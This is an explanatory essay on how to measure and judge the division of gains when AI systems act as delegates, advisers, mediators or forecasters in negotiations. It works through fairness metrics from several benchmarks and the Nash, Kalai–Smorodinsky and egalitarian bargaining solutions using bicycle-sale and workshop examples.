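# Fair Division in AI-Mediated Bargaining: Measuring the Gap Between the Parties and Deciding Whether to Correct It

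## What is a bargain, and what can an AI system do in one?

Bargaining is the process by which people who would all profit from a deal settle its terms. Examples include wage negotiations, house sales, trade treaties and a couple's argument over who does the housework. In *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, Muthoo (2000) explains that the parties in such cases have a common interest in co-operating but opposed interests over exactly how. AI systems now take part in bargaining too. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, can suggest offers to one side, negotiate in a person's place, or propose terms to both sides at once. Fair division is the study of who should get how much of what a deal produces. When an AI system is involved, this is partly a question of design, because whoever builds the system chooses its objective.

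### One price and two limits

Suppose someone is selling a used bicycle. The seller will take no less than $400, the buyer will pay no more than $600, and they settle at $560.

Each limit is a reservation value, the worst terms a party would accept. It depends on the disagreement point, which is what each party has if there is no deal. Here the seller would keep a bicycle they value at $400, and the buyer would keep their money. A party's gain is how much more the deal is worth to them than the disagreement point. At a price of $560, the seller gains $160, and the buyer, who values the bicycle at $600, gains $40. The gains add up to the surplus of $200, which is the difference between the two reservation values and is the same at any price between them.

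Negotiation manuals use BATNA, the "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", for much the same thing as the disagreement point. Sebenius (2017), in *BATNAs in Negotiation*, treats it as the answer to the question "as compared to what?" and warns against some common mistakes. One is saying "no BATNA" to mean a bad one. A job applicant with no other offer can still stay unemployed and keep looking. Another is assuming that the alternative must lie outside the relationship. For a married couple, or a supplier with a single customer, a "no" usually leads to more negotiation.

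The parties' alternatives can also change while they bargain. If a neighbour offers the seller $450 for the bicycle, the seller's reservation value rises to $450, but the price may well stay at $560. Muthoo explains that an outside offer strengthens a party's bargaining position only if it beats what that party would have got anyway, since otherwise the threat to take it isn't credible. If the price doesn't change, the seller's gain falls to $110 and the surplus to $150, which is one reason why nobody can judge a deal's fairness from its price alone.

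Patience is Muthoo's main explanation for why a price would be $560 rather than $500. In his own example, a seller values a house at £50,000 and a buyer values it at £70,000. If both are equally impatient, Muthoo expects them to split the surplus equally and settle at £60,000. If the buyer desperately needs a home and the seller is in no hurry, Muthoo expects a price of about £69,000. Fear that the talks will collapse also weakens whichever side minds the risk more. Muthoo adds that poor people are typically more eager to settle than rich ones, so poverty itself weakens a bargainer. An uneven split may therefore come from skill, luck or need, and we can't tell which from the numbers alone.

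### When money is not enough

Dollars work well as a measure for the bicycle because the two people are arguing only about price. A job offer is harder to measure because it includes a salary, hours, a start date and perhaps a desk by the window, and two people may rank the same package quite differently. Economists deal with this by giving each outcome a number, called its utility, that expresses how much a person prefers it to the others.

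*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), which founded the mathematical theory of bargaining, derives these numbers from choices between gambles. For example, a person might prefer a Cadillac to a Buick and a Buick to nothing. If we set the utility of nothing at 0 and of the Cadillac at 1, and the person finds a guaranteed Buick exactly as good as a 70% chance of the Cadillac and a 30% chance of nothing, then the Buick has a utility of 0.7.

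The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, as it is with Celsius and Fahrenheit. If *u* is a correct utility function for someone, so is *au* + *b* for any positive *a*, because it represents the same preferences. Nash sets the zero at the disagreement point, so each person's utility from a deal equals their gain from it. But the theory doesn't fix the size of one person's unit relative to another's, so it can't establish that 10 units for one party is more than 5 for the other. Money solves this problem only approximately. Nash allows it as a stand-in for utility when each extra dollar matters about as much as the last over the range of sums at stake. That is plausible for a few hundred dollars between two financially comfortable people, but much less so if the buyer is short of money for rent.

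### Creating value and dividing it

In the bicycle sale, the surplus is fixed at $200 and the parties can only divide it. Most real bargains involve more than price. *Value Creation*, a guide from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, recommends adding other issues even in the sale of a used car. Suppose the buyer of the bicycle would pay $30 to have it delivered, and the seller, who drives past anyway, could deliver it for $5 worth of trouble. Including delivery raises the surplus from $200 to $225, though someone still has to decide who gets the extra $25.

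Nash gives a fuller case, in which Bill and Jack barter small possessions without money. Jack's pen is worth 10 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, while Bill's book is worth 2 to Bill and 4 to Jack. If they swap just these two things, Bill gains 8 and Jack gains 3. If Bill instead gives up his book, whip, ball and bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. Moving from the smaller swap to the larger one is a Pareto improvement, a change that helps at least one party and harms neither. No Pareto improvement on the larger swap is possible, so it lies on the Pareto frontier, the set of deals in which neither party can do better without making the other worse off.

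The frontier contains many deals, however. If Jack keeps his knife and the rest of the larger swap goes ahead, Bill gains 6 and Jack gains 7. That deal is also on the frontier, and the choice between the two is purely a question of division. The gains of 12 and 5 from the larger swap don't show that Bill did better than Jack, because multiplying all of Jack's numbers by three would turn his 5 into 15 without changing his preferences. In the bicycle sale, every price from $400 to $600 is on the frontier, because each dollar that one side gives up goes to the other. Choosing among those prices requires a rule other than efficiency, and there are several rival rules of fair division.

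In practice the two activities interfere with each other. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) explain that parties could find better deals by revealing what they care about, but whoever reveals it risks exploitation. A buyer who admits to needing the bicycle by Friday makes the delivery arrangement possible but also gives the seller a reason to hold out for $590. People therefore withhold such information and reach worse deals. Yang and Nyarko cite a meta-analysis of 32 studies in which the parties wanted the same outcome on some issue and still failed to get it in one agreement out of five. AI systems may be useful for finding value that people miss, but the larger surplus can still go almost entirely to one side, and fair division concerns how it is split.

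### Four roles for an AI system

An AI system can take part in a bargain as a delegate, an adviser, a neutral third party or a forecaster. What it can do about the division depends on the information it has and on how far its output binds anyone.

A delegate negotiates for one party, using what its user has told it and what the other side says and offers. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude models interviewed employees about what they might sell or buy, then did all the trading for them. In the bicycle sale, the seller's delegate would know about the $400 but would have to guess at the $600. A delegate has almost full control over its own side of the bargain, since it makes offers and accepts or refuses the other side's, but the other party can always say no.

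An adviser also serves one party and can have the same information, but the user does the negotiating. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) compared the two arrangements by having 243 people play a trading game in groups of three, swapping coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players. They used the same language model in every role. As an adviser, it recommended a move, which the user could accept or revise. As a delegate, it made the move, and the user could read its reasons but could not veto the move. As a coach, a variant of the adviser, it waited for the user to draft a move and then commented on it. When asked which they would choose if they played again, 44% of participants picked the adviser and 19% the delegate.

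That preference for control affects how much surplus the players create. In the adviser games, accepted trades that began with the AI's help created about 20% more joint surplus than trades that players devised alone. Yet players often rewrote or ignored the advice, and groups with an adviser ended up with hardly more surplus than earlier groups of unaided people. Groups with a delegate did better, but the improvement is no longer statistically significant once Zhu and colleagues correct for having made three comparisons. The time limit may also have favoured the delegate, because players had 60 seconds to make a proposal and the model took about ten of them to respond, which left less time to weigh the advice. Even so, a delegate clearly has more power than an adviser. An adviser can tell the seller that $500 would be a fairer price for the bicycle, and the seller can still ask for $560,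 whereas a delegate could offer $500 itself if the seller had no veto.

A neutral serves both parties, as a mediator does. Yang and Nyarko built one for the sale of a fictional web domain. The buyer and seller first negotiated a deal by themselves. The system, running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, then received that deal and the transcript, and interviewed each party in confidence. It used the interviews to draft a replacement deal, which took effect only if both parties accepted it. Otherwise the first deal stood. A neutral in this position may know more than either party does. If both were candid, it could learn of the $400 and the $600 and work out the whole surplus, which no delegate or adviser could do with certainty. But buyers have a reason to understate what they would pay, and sellers have a reason to overstate what they need. Yang and Nyarko's neutral also cannot impose a deal, so it influences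 the outcome by choosing which proposal the parties consider.

A forecaster predicts the outcome of a bargain without taking part in it. Singh (2026), in *Bridging Semantics and Strategy*, trained a model on records of people negotiating, including 1,030 dialogues in which two campers divide food, water and firewood. The model uses the dialogue and any available data on each side's fallback, budget and priorities to predict whether they will reach a deal and how much utility each will get. Singh intends it for negotiation-support tools, which could alert people to a lopsided deal, but the forecast changes nothing until somebody acts on it. Part of the training procedure is labelled "fairness"; it penalises the model for mispredicting the difference between the parties. In the bicycle sale, where the gains differ by $120, a forecast of equal gains would be an error and a forecast of a $120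 difference would be perfect. The label can mislead because this training makes a system better at describing an inequality without giving it any tendency to reduce one.

### Fair outcomes and fair procedures

People may object to a deal because of the split or because of how it came about. CORE Econ's *The rules of the game*, a unit of an economics textbook, separates the two with a story about friends who find a $100 bill in the street. If An picks it up and offers Bai one cent, most people think the outcome unfair, though they may change their minds on learning that An is homeless and Bai well off. If An offers Bai $50, the outcome seems fair until we learn that Bai had threatened her. Judging the outcome requires only the allocation and some view of what should be equal, such as income or happiness, while judging the procedure requires knowing whether the exchange was voluntary, whether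 both had an equal chance, and whether anybody lied. Some people hold that any split is fair if the procedure was. On that view, $560 for the bicycle is fair if both parties bargained freely and honestly, and $500 would be unfair if the buyer got it by inventing a rival seller. AI systems raise both worries, since one party may have a much more capable delegate and may also get most of the surplus. Each worry needs separate evidence. Singh concedes that a measure built on final utilities, like his own, leaves out procedural justice.

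Any deal in which an AI system takes part raises two questions. The first, a factual one, is how much the two parties' gains differ. In the bicycle sale the gap is $120, which anyone can check by subtraction. Bill and Jack's utilities have no common unit, so it is not obvious that the gap between their gains can be given a number. The second question is whether the system should do anything about the gap.

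## How is the gap between the parties measured?

The $120 utility gap in the bicycle sale is the difference between the two parties' gains. Researchers who study AI negotiators also compare gains as shares, as a ratio or as a product, and some start from the prices the parties hoped for instead of the prices they would accept. These measures can rank the same two deals differently, so a claim that one system is "fairer" than another means little unless we know which measure was used.

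### Differences, shares and ratios

In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), an experiment in which language models haggle over a commodity, the measure is the seller's gain minus the buyer's, or the "seller's advantage". If *p* is the price, *s* the seller's reservation value and *b* the buyer's, the formula is

(*p* − *s*) − (*b* − *p*) = 2*p* − *s* − *b*.

For the bicycle this comes to 1,120 − 400 − 600 = $120. At a price of $500 the gap is zero, and at $440 it is −$120 because the buyer gains more than the seller. The sign matters when we average over many deals. If one bicycle sells at $560 and an identical one at $440, the sellers' advantage averages zero, although each deal has a gap of $120. We should keep the sign to learn whether sellers as a group do better than buyers, but drop it before averaging to learn how unequal the typical deal is.

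A $120 gap is trivial in a house sale but large in a lamp sale. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for negotiating agents, therefore treats raw gains as a secondary measure and divides one party's gain by the available surplus. For the bicycle, the seller's share is 160/200, or 80%, and the buyer's is 20%.

Average shares also depend on how failed talks are counted. *TERMS-Bench* counts them as zero. A delegate that wins 80% of the surplus in half its negotiations and gets no deal in the rest would then score 40%, the same as one that takes 40% every time, so the benchmark also reports the quality of completed deals separately. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) handles a similar case, in which two players can make a deal that leaves a third with nothing. It analyses payoffs with the excluded player's zero included, and then for only the rounds in which the player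 was part of the deal. A measure confined to completed deals would miss the problem if AI negotiators often left certain people without a deal.

The ratio of the two gains is 4 to 1. As long as the parties divide the whole surplus, this ratio gives the same information as the shares, but it becomes unstable when one gain is close to zero. The ratio is 19 to 1 at $590 and 199 to 1 at $599. At $600 the buyer gains nothing, so the ratio is undefined.

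Differences and ratios can also move in opposite directions when the surplus grows. Suppose the sale now includes delivery, which is worth $30 to the buyer and costs the seller $5, and the price rises to $580. The buyer now gains $50 and the seller $175, so both are better off. The dollar gap has risen from $120 to $125, but the ratio has fallen from 4 to 1 to 3.5 to 1. A system designed only to minimise the dollar gap would reject this change, while one designed to bring the proportions closer to equal would accept it.

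So far, the standard of comparison has been an equal split. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of simulated supply contracts, instead compares language models with a theoretical bargainer who reasons correctly from limited information. The choice of standard can completely change the measured gap. In Muthoo's house sale with a desperate buyer, the expected price of £69,000 gives the seller 95% of the surplus. That is a gap of £18,000 by the equal-split standard but no gap by the theoretical one, because a delegate that got this price for the seller would have added nothing to the advantage the seller already had. We can therefore use a benchmark of rational play to find out whether an AI system changed the division, but not whether the division was fair in the first place.

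### AgenticPay's map of deals

None of these numbers shows whether the parties found all the available value. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) plots efficiency and division together. In its benchmark, AgenticPay, language models trade goods and services such as phones, taxi rides and apartment rentals, and negotiate over delivery times or lease lengths as well as price. The paper divides each party's gain by the largest joint gain that any contract between them could produce. The results, *r*_b for the buyer and *r*_s for the seller, add up to at most 1.

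Each deal can then be plotted as a point, with the buyer's number on one axis and the seller's on the other. The line *r*_b + *r*_s = 1 is the Pareto frontier, where neither party can gain without the other losing. Liu and colleagues draw a band of 0.05 along it to include deals that come close. The $560 bicycle deal is at 0.2 for the buyer and 0.8 for the seller, which add up to 1, so it is on the frontier.

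Liu and colleagues judge the balance by multiplying the two numbers. For any fixed sum, the product is largest when the numbers are equal, so the maximum is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. They call a deal fair and efficient if it is near the frontier and its product is at least 0.20. The $560 bicycle deal has a product of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so it does not qualify. On the frontier, the threshold requires the worse-off party to get at least 27.6% of the surplus, so any price for the bicycle between about $455 and $545 would pass. The exact cutoff is a choice, and at 0.15 the $560 deal would count as fair.

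The product alone cannot distinguish inequality from waste. If each party got 0.4 and a fifth of the surplus went unclaimed, the product would again be 0.16, so the frontier test is also needed. Whether a deal counts as wasteful depends on which alternatives the analyst includes. Once delivery is an option, the most the two parties could gain together is $225. The $560 sale without delivery then produces only 89% of that maximum and drops out of the frontier band.

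AgenticPay's main score, the GlobalScore, also includes the product, but multiplied by four so that it runs from 0 to 1. The paper uses the letter Q for both versions, so it is easy to apply the 0.20 threshold to the wrong one. A valid deal earns 10 points as a completion bonus, 10 as an efficiency bonus and up to 80 for the product, and the total shrinks by 1% with every round after the first. An immediate sale of the bicycle at $560 would score 71.2, and one at $500 would score 100. At $600, where the buyer gains nothing, the score would still be 20. A model can therefore raise its GlobalScore by closing more deals, or closing them sooner, without dividing the gains more equally.

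Liu and colleagues also report the sum of the two numbers and the smaller of the two. For the bicycle, the sum is 1 at every price from $400 to $600, so it doesn't show how the parties divided the gains. The smaller number is the natural measure for someone who cares mainly about how badly the worse-off party did. It is 0.2 at $560 and reaches 0.5 at $500.

Another approach is to pick a deal that is fair under some theory and measure how far the actual deal is from it. In a bachelor's thesis, *Investigation of the fairness metrics in automated negotiations*, Rubio Bizcaino (2022) ran simulated negotiations and found that, of several measures, this one most consistently reflected whether agents took fairness into account. For the bicycle, if dollars stand in for utility, several theories give a fair price of $500, which is $60 from the actual price. In less symmetrical cases the theories give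 different answers, and Rubio Bizcaino points out that whoever chooses a metric indirectly builds in their own view of fairness.

### Scores based on what people hoped for

People usually enter a negotiation with a target, a price they hope for, as well as a limit. Chatterjee, Miller and Parepally (2024), in *AgreeMate*, trained language models to haggle and scored the fairness of each price by its distance from the midpoint of the two targets:

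fairness = 1 − 2 × |price − midpoint| ÷ (seller's target − buyer's target).

A price midway between the two parties' targets scores 1, and a price at either target scores 0. The printed formula subtracts the seller's target from itself, but the companion formula for bias shows the intended term.

Suppose each party's target is the other's reservation value, $600 for the seller and $400 for the buyer. The midpoint is $500, and the $560 deal scores 1 − 120/200 = 0.4. In this special case, the score is one minus the utility gap as a share of the surplus. If the targets are a more modest $580 and $420, the midpoint is still $500 but the score falls to 0.25, even though the price and both parties' gains are unchanged.

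The problem gets worse if only one side's target changes. Chatterjee and colleagues tested their models on a dataset of Craigslist classified ads that sets the buyer's target at 50%, 70% or 90% of the listing price. If the bicycle were listed at $600 and the seller's target were $580, the buyer's target would be $300, $420 or $540. The same $560 deal would then score 0.14, 0.25 or a perfect 1. An expensive deal therefore looks fair when the buyer has learned to expect little, which is a serious defect if AI systems are to serve people with very different expectations.

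Scores can also fall below zero when the price lands beyond one party's target, although Chatterjee and colleagues describe 0 as maximally unfair. They report an average of −0.50 for one pairing of passive buyers with passive sellers. With targets of $580 and $420, a price of $600 would score −0.25, even though it is still barely acceptable to the buyer. The midpoint score is best read as a measure of how evenly the deal met the two parties' hopes. Their separate "bias" score adds the direction, running from −1 at the seller's target to +1 at the buyer's. With the same targets, the bicycle deal has a bias score of −0.75.

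### What a dollar or a point leaves out

All the figures for the bicycle count a dollar to the buyer as equal to a dollar to the seller. Suppose paying $560 instead of $600 leaves the buyer with $90 for the month instead of $50, and selling at $560 instead of $400 leaves the seller with $8,160 in the bank instead of $8,000. The seller gains more money, $160 compared with the buyer's $40. But if we assume, as economists often do, that each doubling of someone's money adds the same amount to their wellbeing, the buyer's gain in wellbeing is about 30 times the seller's.

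Wealth also distorts the measured gains, because a reservation value depends on what a person can afford as well as on how much they want the thing. A rich buyer with a mild interest in cycling might pay up to $900 for the bicycle, and at $560 would have a measured gain of $340. A buyer who needs it to get to work but can't pay more than $600 would have a measured gain of $40. It would be odd to conclude that the rich buyer got more out of the purchase.

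Still, there are good reasons to report the gap in dollars. A welfare comparison requires information about both parties' finances, which they may not want to give, and an assumption about how much money matters to each of them, which they may not agree with. Calculating dollar gains requires only the price and the two parties' limits. It is sensible to state the unit, so that nobody mistakes a utility gap of $120 for a finding about who benefited more. Rescaling one party's utilities can also change which deal a theory recommends.

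Laboratory studies avoid some of these difficulties by assigning the values. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, a player's payoff is the number of points they hold multiplied by the value of a point at the time of agreement. The AgenticPay benchmark gives each model a monetary value for every contract term. The gap can then be calculated exactly, but it reflects people's real interests only as well as the assigned values do. Liu and colleagues tested how much their own values mattered by rescoring the same contracts with diminishing returns on the terms other than price, and the top two models swapped places on the product measure. They kept the value of money linear, so the test does not show what would happen if a dollar mattered more to one party than to the other.

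### Hidden limits and half-formed preferences

Outside the laboratory, the main obstacle is that nobody knows both reservation values. *Used Car Salesbots?* draws them at random for every trial and can therefore compute the gap to the dollar, but real buyers and sellers may misstate theirs. Suppose the seller of the bicycle claims to need at least $550, and the buyer claims to be able to pay at most $570. On those figures, each gains $10 from a price of $560 and the deal looks equal, although the true gap is still $120.

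Results so far are discouraging on whether an AI system can work out the other side's limit from the conversation. In *PrefBench*, Lei (2026) had language models sell to simulated buyers without telling them what each buyer would pay. Across 7,500 test episodes, the models closed more than 99% of their deals, but the best model's average profit was only slightly above the random baseline and far below that of a simple rule for making concessions. Poor tactics may explain some of the low profits, so this isn't a clean test of how well the models guessed the buyers' limits. It does show that a system can be very good at reaching agreements even when it can tell little about how the surplus is being split.

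A delegate or adviser should at least be able to learn its own user's preferences. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) has a language model estimate a user's trade-offs, such as willingness to pay, before the user has made any choices. Across seven datasets, this beat starting from no information and was about as useful as survey data from 6 to 40 people. But most of the benefit came from the model's general knowledge of the task, and little came from information about the individual. A model may be able to estimate roughly what people pay for a used bicycle but not what this buyer would pay. The model's stated uncertainty ranges were also far too narrow. If the buyer's limit could be anywhere from $570 to $650, then the gap at a price of $560 could be between $70 and $150, and a system that reported $120 "give or take $5" would mislead everyone who relied on it.

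Asking users more questions helps only if they have answers. *AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark for AI assistants, includes preferences that users withhold, that are flexible, that nobody could satisfy, or that arise only during the conversation. Someone buying their first bicycle may not know whether they care about delivery until the seller mentions it, so before then there is no settled value for the system to measure. In the benchmark, prompting the models to reason about their uncertainty didn't improve the results, although the users were simulated.

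Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tested elicitation on real people. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and had a five-minute chat with Claude about what they liked to read, after which a Claude agent traded on their behalf. Each person also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared this ranking with the one the agent made for that person. The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs of books, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

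Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, and it may be, but it is a weak basis for measuring gains. An agent that swapped one of those books for another would be wrong about 39% of the time on whether its user was better or worse off. Even a perfect ranking would show only that a person prefers the thriller to the cookbook, not by how much. Nash's method of comparing gambles would supply that information, but few people want to answer questions about lotteries to trade a paperback. Anthropic also found that missing information about the participants limited the market more than poor trading did.

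### Asking people whether a deal was fair

Asking the parties how they feel about a deal is much easier than finding out their limits. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), which compares AI mediators with human ones, draws its questions from the Subjective Value Inventory, a standard survey in negotiation research. The survey covers the terms of the deal, how competent the negotiator felt, how fair the process seemed, and how much the parties trust each other. The last three have no counterpart in the formulas above.

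Feelings about a deal can also improve for reasons unrelated to its terms. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), a report on a large competition between AI agents, recorded both the value each agent claimed and its counterpart's rating of the experience. Warm agents received higher ratings, even when the parties had only a fixed sum to divide. Some of those agents may have earned their ratings by conceding more, so it is important to keep the two measures separate. The ratings also came from AI agents, although they correlated with ratings from human participants.

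In Project Deal, an office marketplace in which Claude models traded employees' belongings, Anthropic asked people to rate the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by the stronger model averaged 4.05 and those made by the weaker one 4.06, both near the midpoint, although the stronger model sold the same items for $3.64 more on average. Participants may have had no way of seeing the gap. A person who pays $560 for a bicycle and believes the seller would have refused $550 will probably feel well treated. Participants may also have noticed the prices and not minded a difference of a few dollars between colleagues. The averages could also hide unfair deals, because a deal rated 2 and a deal rated 6 average to a fair 4. The absence of complaints is therefore poor evidence that an AI system is dividing the surplus equally.

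### Choosing a measure

The right measure depends on what someone wants to know about the deal.

| Question | Measure | The $560 deal |
|---|---|---|
| How much more money did one party gain? | Utility gap in dollars | $120, with the seller ahead |
| How was the available surplus divided? | Shares of surplus | 80% and 20% |
| How many times larger was one gain? | Ratio of gains | 4 to 1 |
| Did the parties find all the value? | Sum of normalised gains | 1, the maximum |
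| How did the worse-off party do? | Smaller normalised gain | 0.2 out of a possible 0.5 |
| Was the deal both efficient and balanced? | Product of normalised gains, with a frontier test | 0.16, on the frontier but below the 0.20 threshold |
| Whose hopes did the price come closer to meeting? | Midpoint score, with its sign | 0.4 or 0.25 for the targets above, in the seller's favour |
| Did the AI system change the division? | Comparison with a benchmark of rational play | Depends on each side's patience and information |
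| Did the parties feel fairly treated? | Survey | Unknown until someone asks them |

Shares of surplus are the most useful of these measures for comparing AI delegates across many sales, provided the rate of failed deals is reported with them. For a single deal between two people, the dollar gap is easier to understand and check, and it should come with a range that reflects the uncertainty about the two limits. If one party is much poorer than the other, neither figure is enough to determine who benefited more, and any system presented as measuring welfare should disclose its assumptions about the value of money to each party.

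## Which division would be fair?

In the bicycle sale, three of the four best-known rules for dividing gains lead to a price of $500. The fourth is to maximize the total gain, which doesn't single out a price because the total is the same at any price between the two limits. In a bargain about more than price, the four rules can lead to four different deals.

### One bargain, four answers

Suppose Ada and Ben could share a workshop if they agree on the hours, storage and rent. Without a deal neither gains anything, so the disagreement point is (0, 0), with Ada's utility written first. Ben's favourite deal gives (0, 60), a compromise gives (60, 50), and Ada's favourite gives (100, 20). Each person's numbers come from their own choices between gambles, as in Nash's theory. Ada and Ben can draw lots between two deals to reach any point on the straight line connecting those deals. The Pareto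 frontier therefore runs from (0, 60) through (60, 50) to (100, 20), and everything below it is feasible.

Ada's gain is *x* and Ben's is *y*. Up to *x* = 60, the frontier is *y* = 60 − *x*/6, so Ben loses one point for every six that Ada gains. Above *x* = 60, the frontier is *y* = 95 − 0.75*x*, so Ben loses three points for every four that Ada gains.

The egalitarian solution is the best deal at which *x* = *y*. On the first stretch this means *x* = 60 − *x*/6, so each party gains 51.4.

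The Nash solution maximises the product of the gains, (*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂), where *u* is a party's utility from the deal and *d* its utility at the disagreement point. Here the product is *xy*. It rises along the first stretch and reaches 3,000 at the compromise. On the second stretch it is *x*(95 − 0.75*x*), which peaks where 95 − 1.5*x* = 0, so Ada gains 63.3 and Ben gains 47.5. They could achieve these gains on average with a lottery that picks the compromise with probability 11/12 and Ada's favourite deal with probability 1/12.

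The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain, which is 100 for Ada and 60 for Ben. This means *x*/100 = *y*/60, or *y* = 0.6*x*. Setting 0.6*x* equal to 95 − 0.75*x* gives 70.4 for Ada and 42.2 for Ben, about 70% of each party's maximum.

The utilitarian solution maximises *x* + *y*. Ada gains faster than Ben loses along the whole frontier, so the sum is largest at (100, 20).

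| Solution | Ada's gain | Ben's gain | Utility gap, in points | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 51.4 | 51.4 | 0 | 102.9 |
| Nash | 63.3 | 47.5 | 15.8 | 110.8 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 70.4 | 42.2 | 28.1 | 112.6 |
| Utilitarian | 100 | 20 | 80 | 120 |

Going down the table, each rule is better for Ada and worse for Ben. Either of them could pick the rule that favors them most and defend it with a respectable theory, so we need to choose a rule for reasons that don't depend on who profits from it.

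### Nash's conditions

Nash set out four conditions, or axioms, that a solution ought to meet and proved that only the product rule meets them all. Efficiency rules out a deal if another would give both parties more. Symmetry requires that the parties gain equally if the set of possible gains looks the same when they swap places. Scale invariance requires that changing the units of one person's utility not change the chosen deal, since the units are arbitrary. Independence requires that the parties still choose the same deal if some of the deals they would have rejected become impossible.

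The example can illustrate the proof. Dividing Ada's numbers by 63.3 and Ben's by 47.5, which scale invariance permits, turns the Nash deal into (1, 1). The second stretch of the frontier then lies on the line where the two gains add up to 2, and the first stretch lies on or below it. If every deal on or below that line were available, the set of deals would be symmetrical, and its solution would be (1, 1) by symmetry and efficiency. The real set of deals is part of this larger set and still contains (1, 1), so by independence (1, 1) is also the solution of the real problem.

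It is less clear whether this makes the Nash solution fair. Nash describes it both as what two rational people should expect and as a fair bargain, and he says that the symmetry condition expresses equal bargaining skill. But two equally skilled people may still differ in how much they fear risk, and the product rule favours the one who fears it less. Suppose the bicycle's buyer is short of money, so that the buyer's utility rises with the square root of the dollars gained, while the seller's is proportional to the dollars gained. The Nash solution then gives the buyer only $67 of the $200 surplus, at a price of $533. This is a believable forecast but an odd standard of fairness, because the buyer gets less for being cautious, and people with little money have good reason to be cautious.

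Most of the technical criticism concerns independence. Nash did not name this condition, which economists came to call "independence of irrelevant alternatives". Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, prefers "contraction independence", because the usual name implies that the lost deals were irrelevant. Thomson notes that Nash had misgivings about the condition by 1953, and that Luce and Raiffa criticised it in 1957 because the loss of some deals can favour one party and seem to justify a new division. For example, if the landlord of the workshop forbade every arrangement that gives Ada more than 75, Ada would lose her best possibilities and Ben would lose nothing he wanted, but the Nash solution would stay at (63.3, 47.5).

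### When more options leave someone worse off

*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) keeps efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance but replaces independence with monotonicity. Monotonicity requires that Ben not end up with less if, for every gain Ada might demand, the most he can get alongside it goes up or stays the same.

The Nash solution can break this condition. A quieter machine, for example, could make Ada's favourite arrangement much easier on Ben, so that it gives (100, 45) instead of (100, 20). The new frontier is the straight line from (0, 60) to (100, 45), and for any gain to Ada, Ben can have at least as much as before. But the product of their gains is now largest at (100, 45), so the improvement lowers Ben's gain from 47.5 to 45. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, his gain rises from 42.2 to 48.

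An argument similar to Nash's shows that only this solution meets the four conditions. If we measure each party's gain as a fraction of its maximum, the Kalai–Smorodinsky deal is (0.704, 0.704). We can then define a smaller problem that contains only this deal, the two outcomes in which one party gets its maximum and the other gets nothing, and whatever the parties can reach by drawing lots between these or by wasting some of the gains. The smaller problem is symmetrical, so its solution is (0.704, 0.704). The full problem has the same two maximums and, for any gain to one party, offers the other at least as much as the smaller problem does. By monotonicity, each party must therefore get at least 0.704 in the full problem, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky deal is the only feasible deal that gives both that much.

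The drawback is that the solution depends on deals that nobody would sign. Under the landlord's ban, Ada's maximum drops from 100 to 75 and the solution moves from (70.4, 42.2) to (61.3, 49.0), although the original deal is still allowed. Defenders think this is right, since Ada has less to hope for and so less to give up. Critics reply that it gives people a reason to exaggerate their best case. If Ada could persuade Ben that she had a much better but unrealistic option, she would get more from the deal they actually make.

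### The case for equal gains

*Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (Kalai, 1977) also drops scale invariance. It covers rules that keep the parties' gains in a fixed ratio, such as 1 to 1 or 2 to 1. The egalitarian solution is the 1-to-1 case. It follows from symmetry, a mild form of efficiency, and a stronger kind of monotonicity, which requires that new deals never hurt anyone. Kalai–Smorodinsky doesn't meet this requirement, because Ben would fall from 49.0 to 42.2 if the landlord lifted the ban.

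The derivation is the simplest of the three. It starts with a problem in which neither Ada nor Ben can gain more than 51.4. This problem is symmetrical, so each gains 51.4. The next step adds all the other deals. Adding deals must not leave anyone worse off, so each must still gain at least 51.4, and (51.4, 51.4) is the only feasible deal that gives both of them that much.

Equal gains also have a practical advantage, which Kalai expressed in a condition called step-by-step negotiations. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions*, explains that this condition lets parties solve a small problem first and use its solution as the disagreement point for the rest. Suppose Ada and Ben begin with a pilot agreement that lets them divide 40 points however they like. They take 20 each and negotiate from there. Under the egalitarian solution, they still finish at (51.4,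 51.4). Under the Nash solution, they finish at (60, 50), whereas a single round of talks would have led to (63.3, 47.5), so Ada has a reason to resist the pilot and Ben to insist on it. Rachmilevitch shows that fixed-ratio rules also let parties sign an interim agreement while they are unsure which deals will be possible. Such an agreement protects both parties if the talks collapse and does not change the final terms if they succeed.

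The efficiency condition has to be mild because strict equality can be wasteful. If no arrangement could give Ben more than 30, the egalitarian solution would be (30, 30), even though (86.7, 30) is available and leaves Ben no worse off. Many people would find it perverse to refuse Ada the extra 56.7 points. A common fix, which Rachmilevitch also discusses, is to equalise first and then let one party gain more as long as the other doesn't lose. This gives (86.7, 30), but the modified rule no longer has the step-by-step property.

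### Doubling one person's scale

We can double all of Ben's numbers without changing his preferences, as with Jack's in Nash's barter example. The frontier then runs from (0, 120) through (60, 100) to (100, 40).

| Solution | Deal on the new scales | Same deal on the old scales | Utility gap on the new scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | (76, 76) | (76, 38) | 0 |
| Nash | (63.3, 95) | (63.3, 47.5) | 31.7, Ben ahead |
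| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (70.4, 84.4) | (70.4, 42.2) | 14.1, Ben ahead |
| Utilitarian | (60, 100) | (60, 50) | 40, Ben ahead |

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions give the same deals as before. But at the Nash deal, Ada has gone from 15.8 points ahead to 31.7 points behind, even though her hours and rent are the same.

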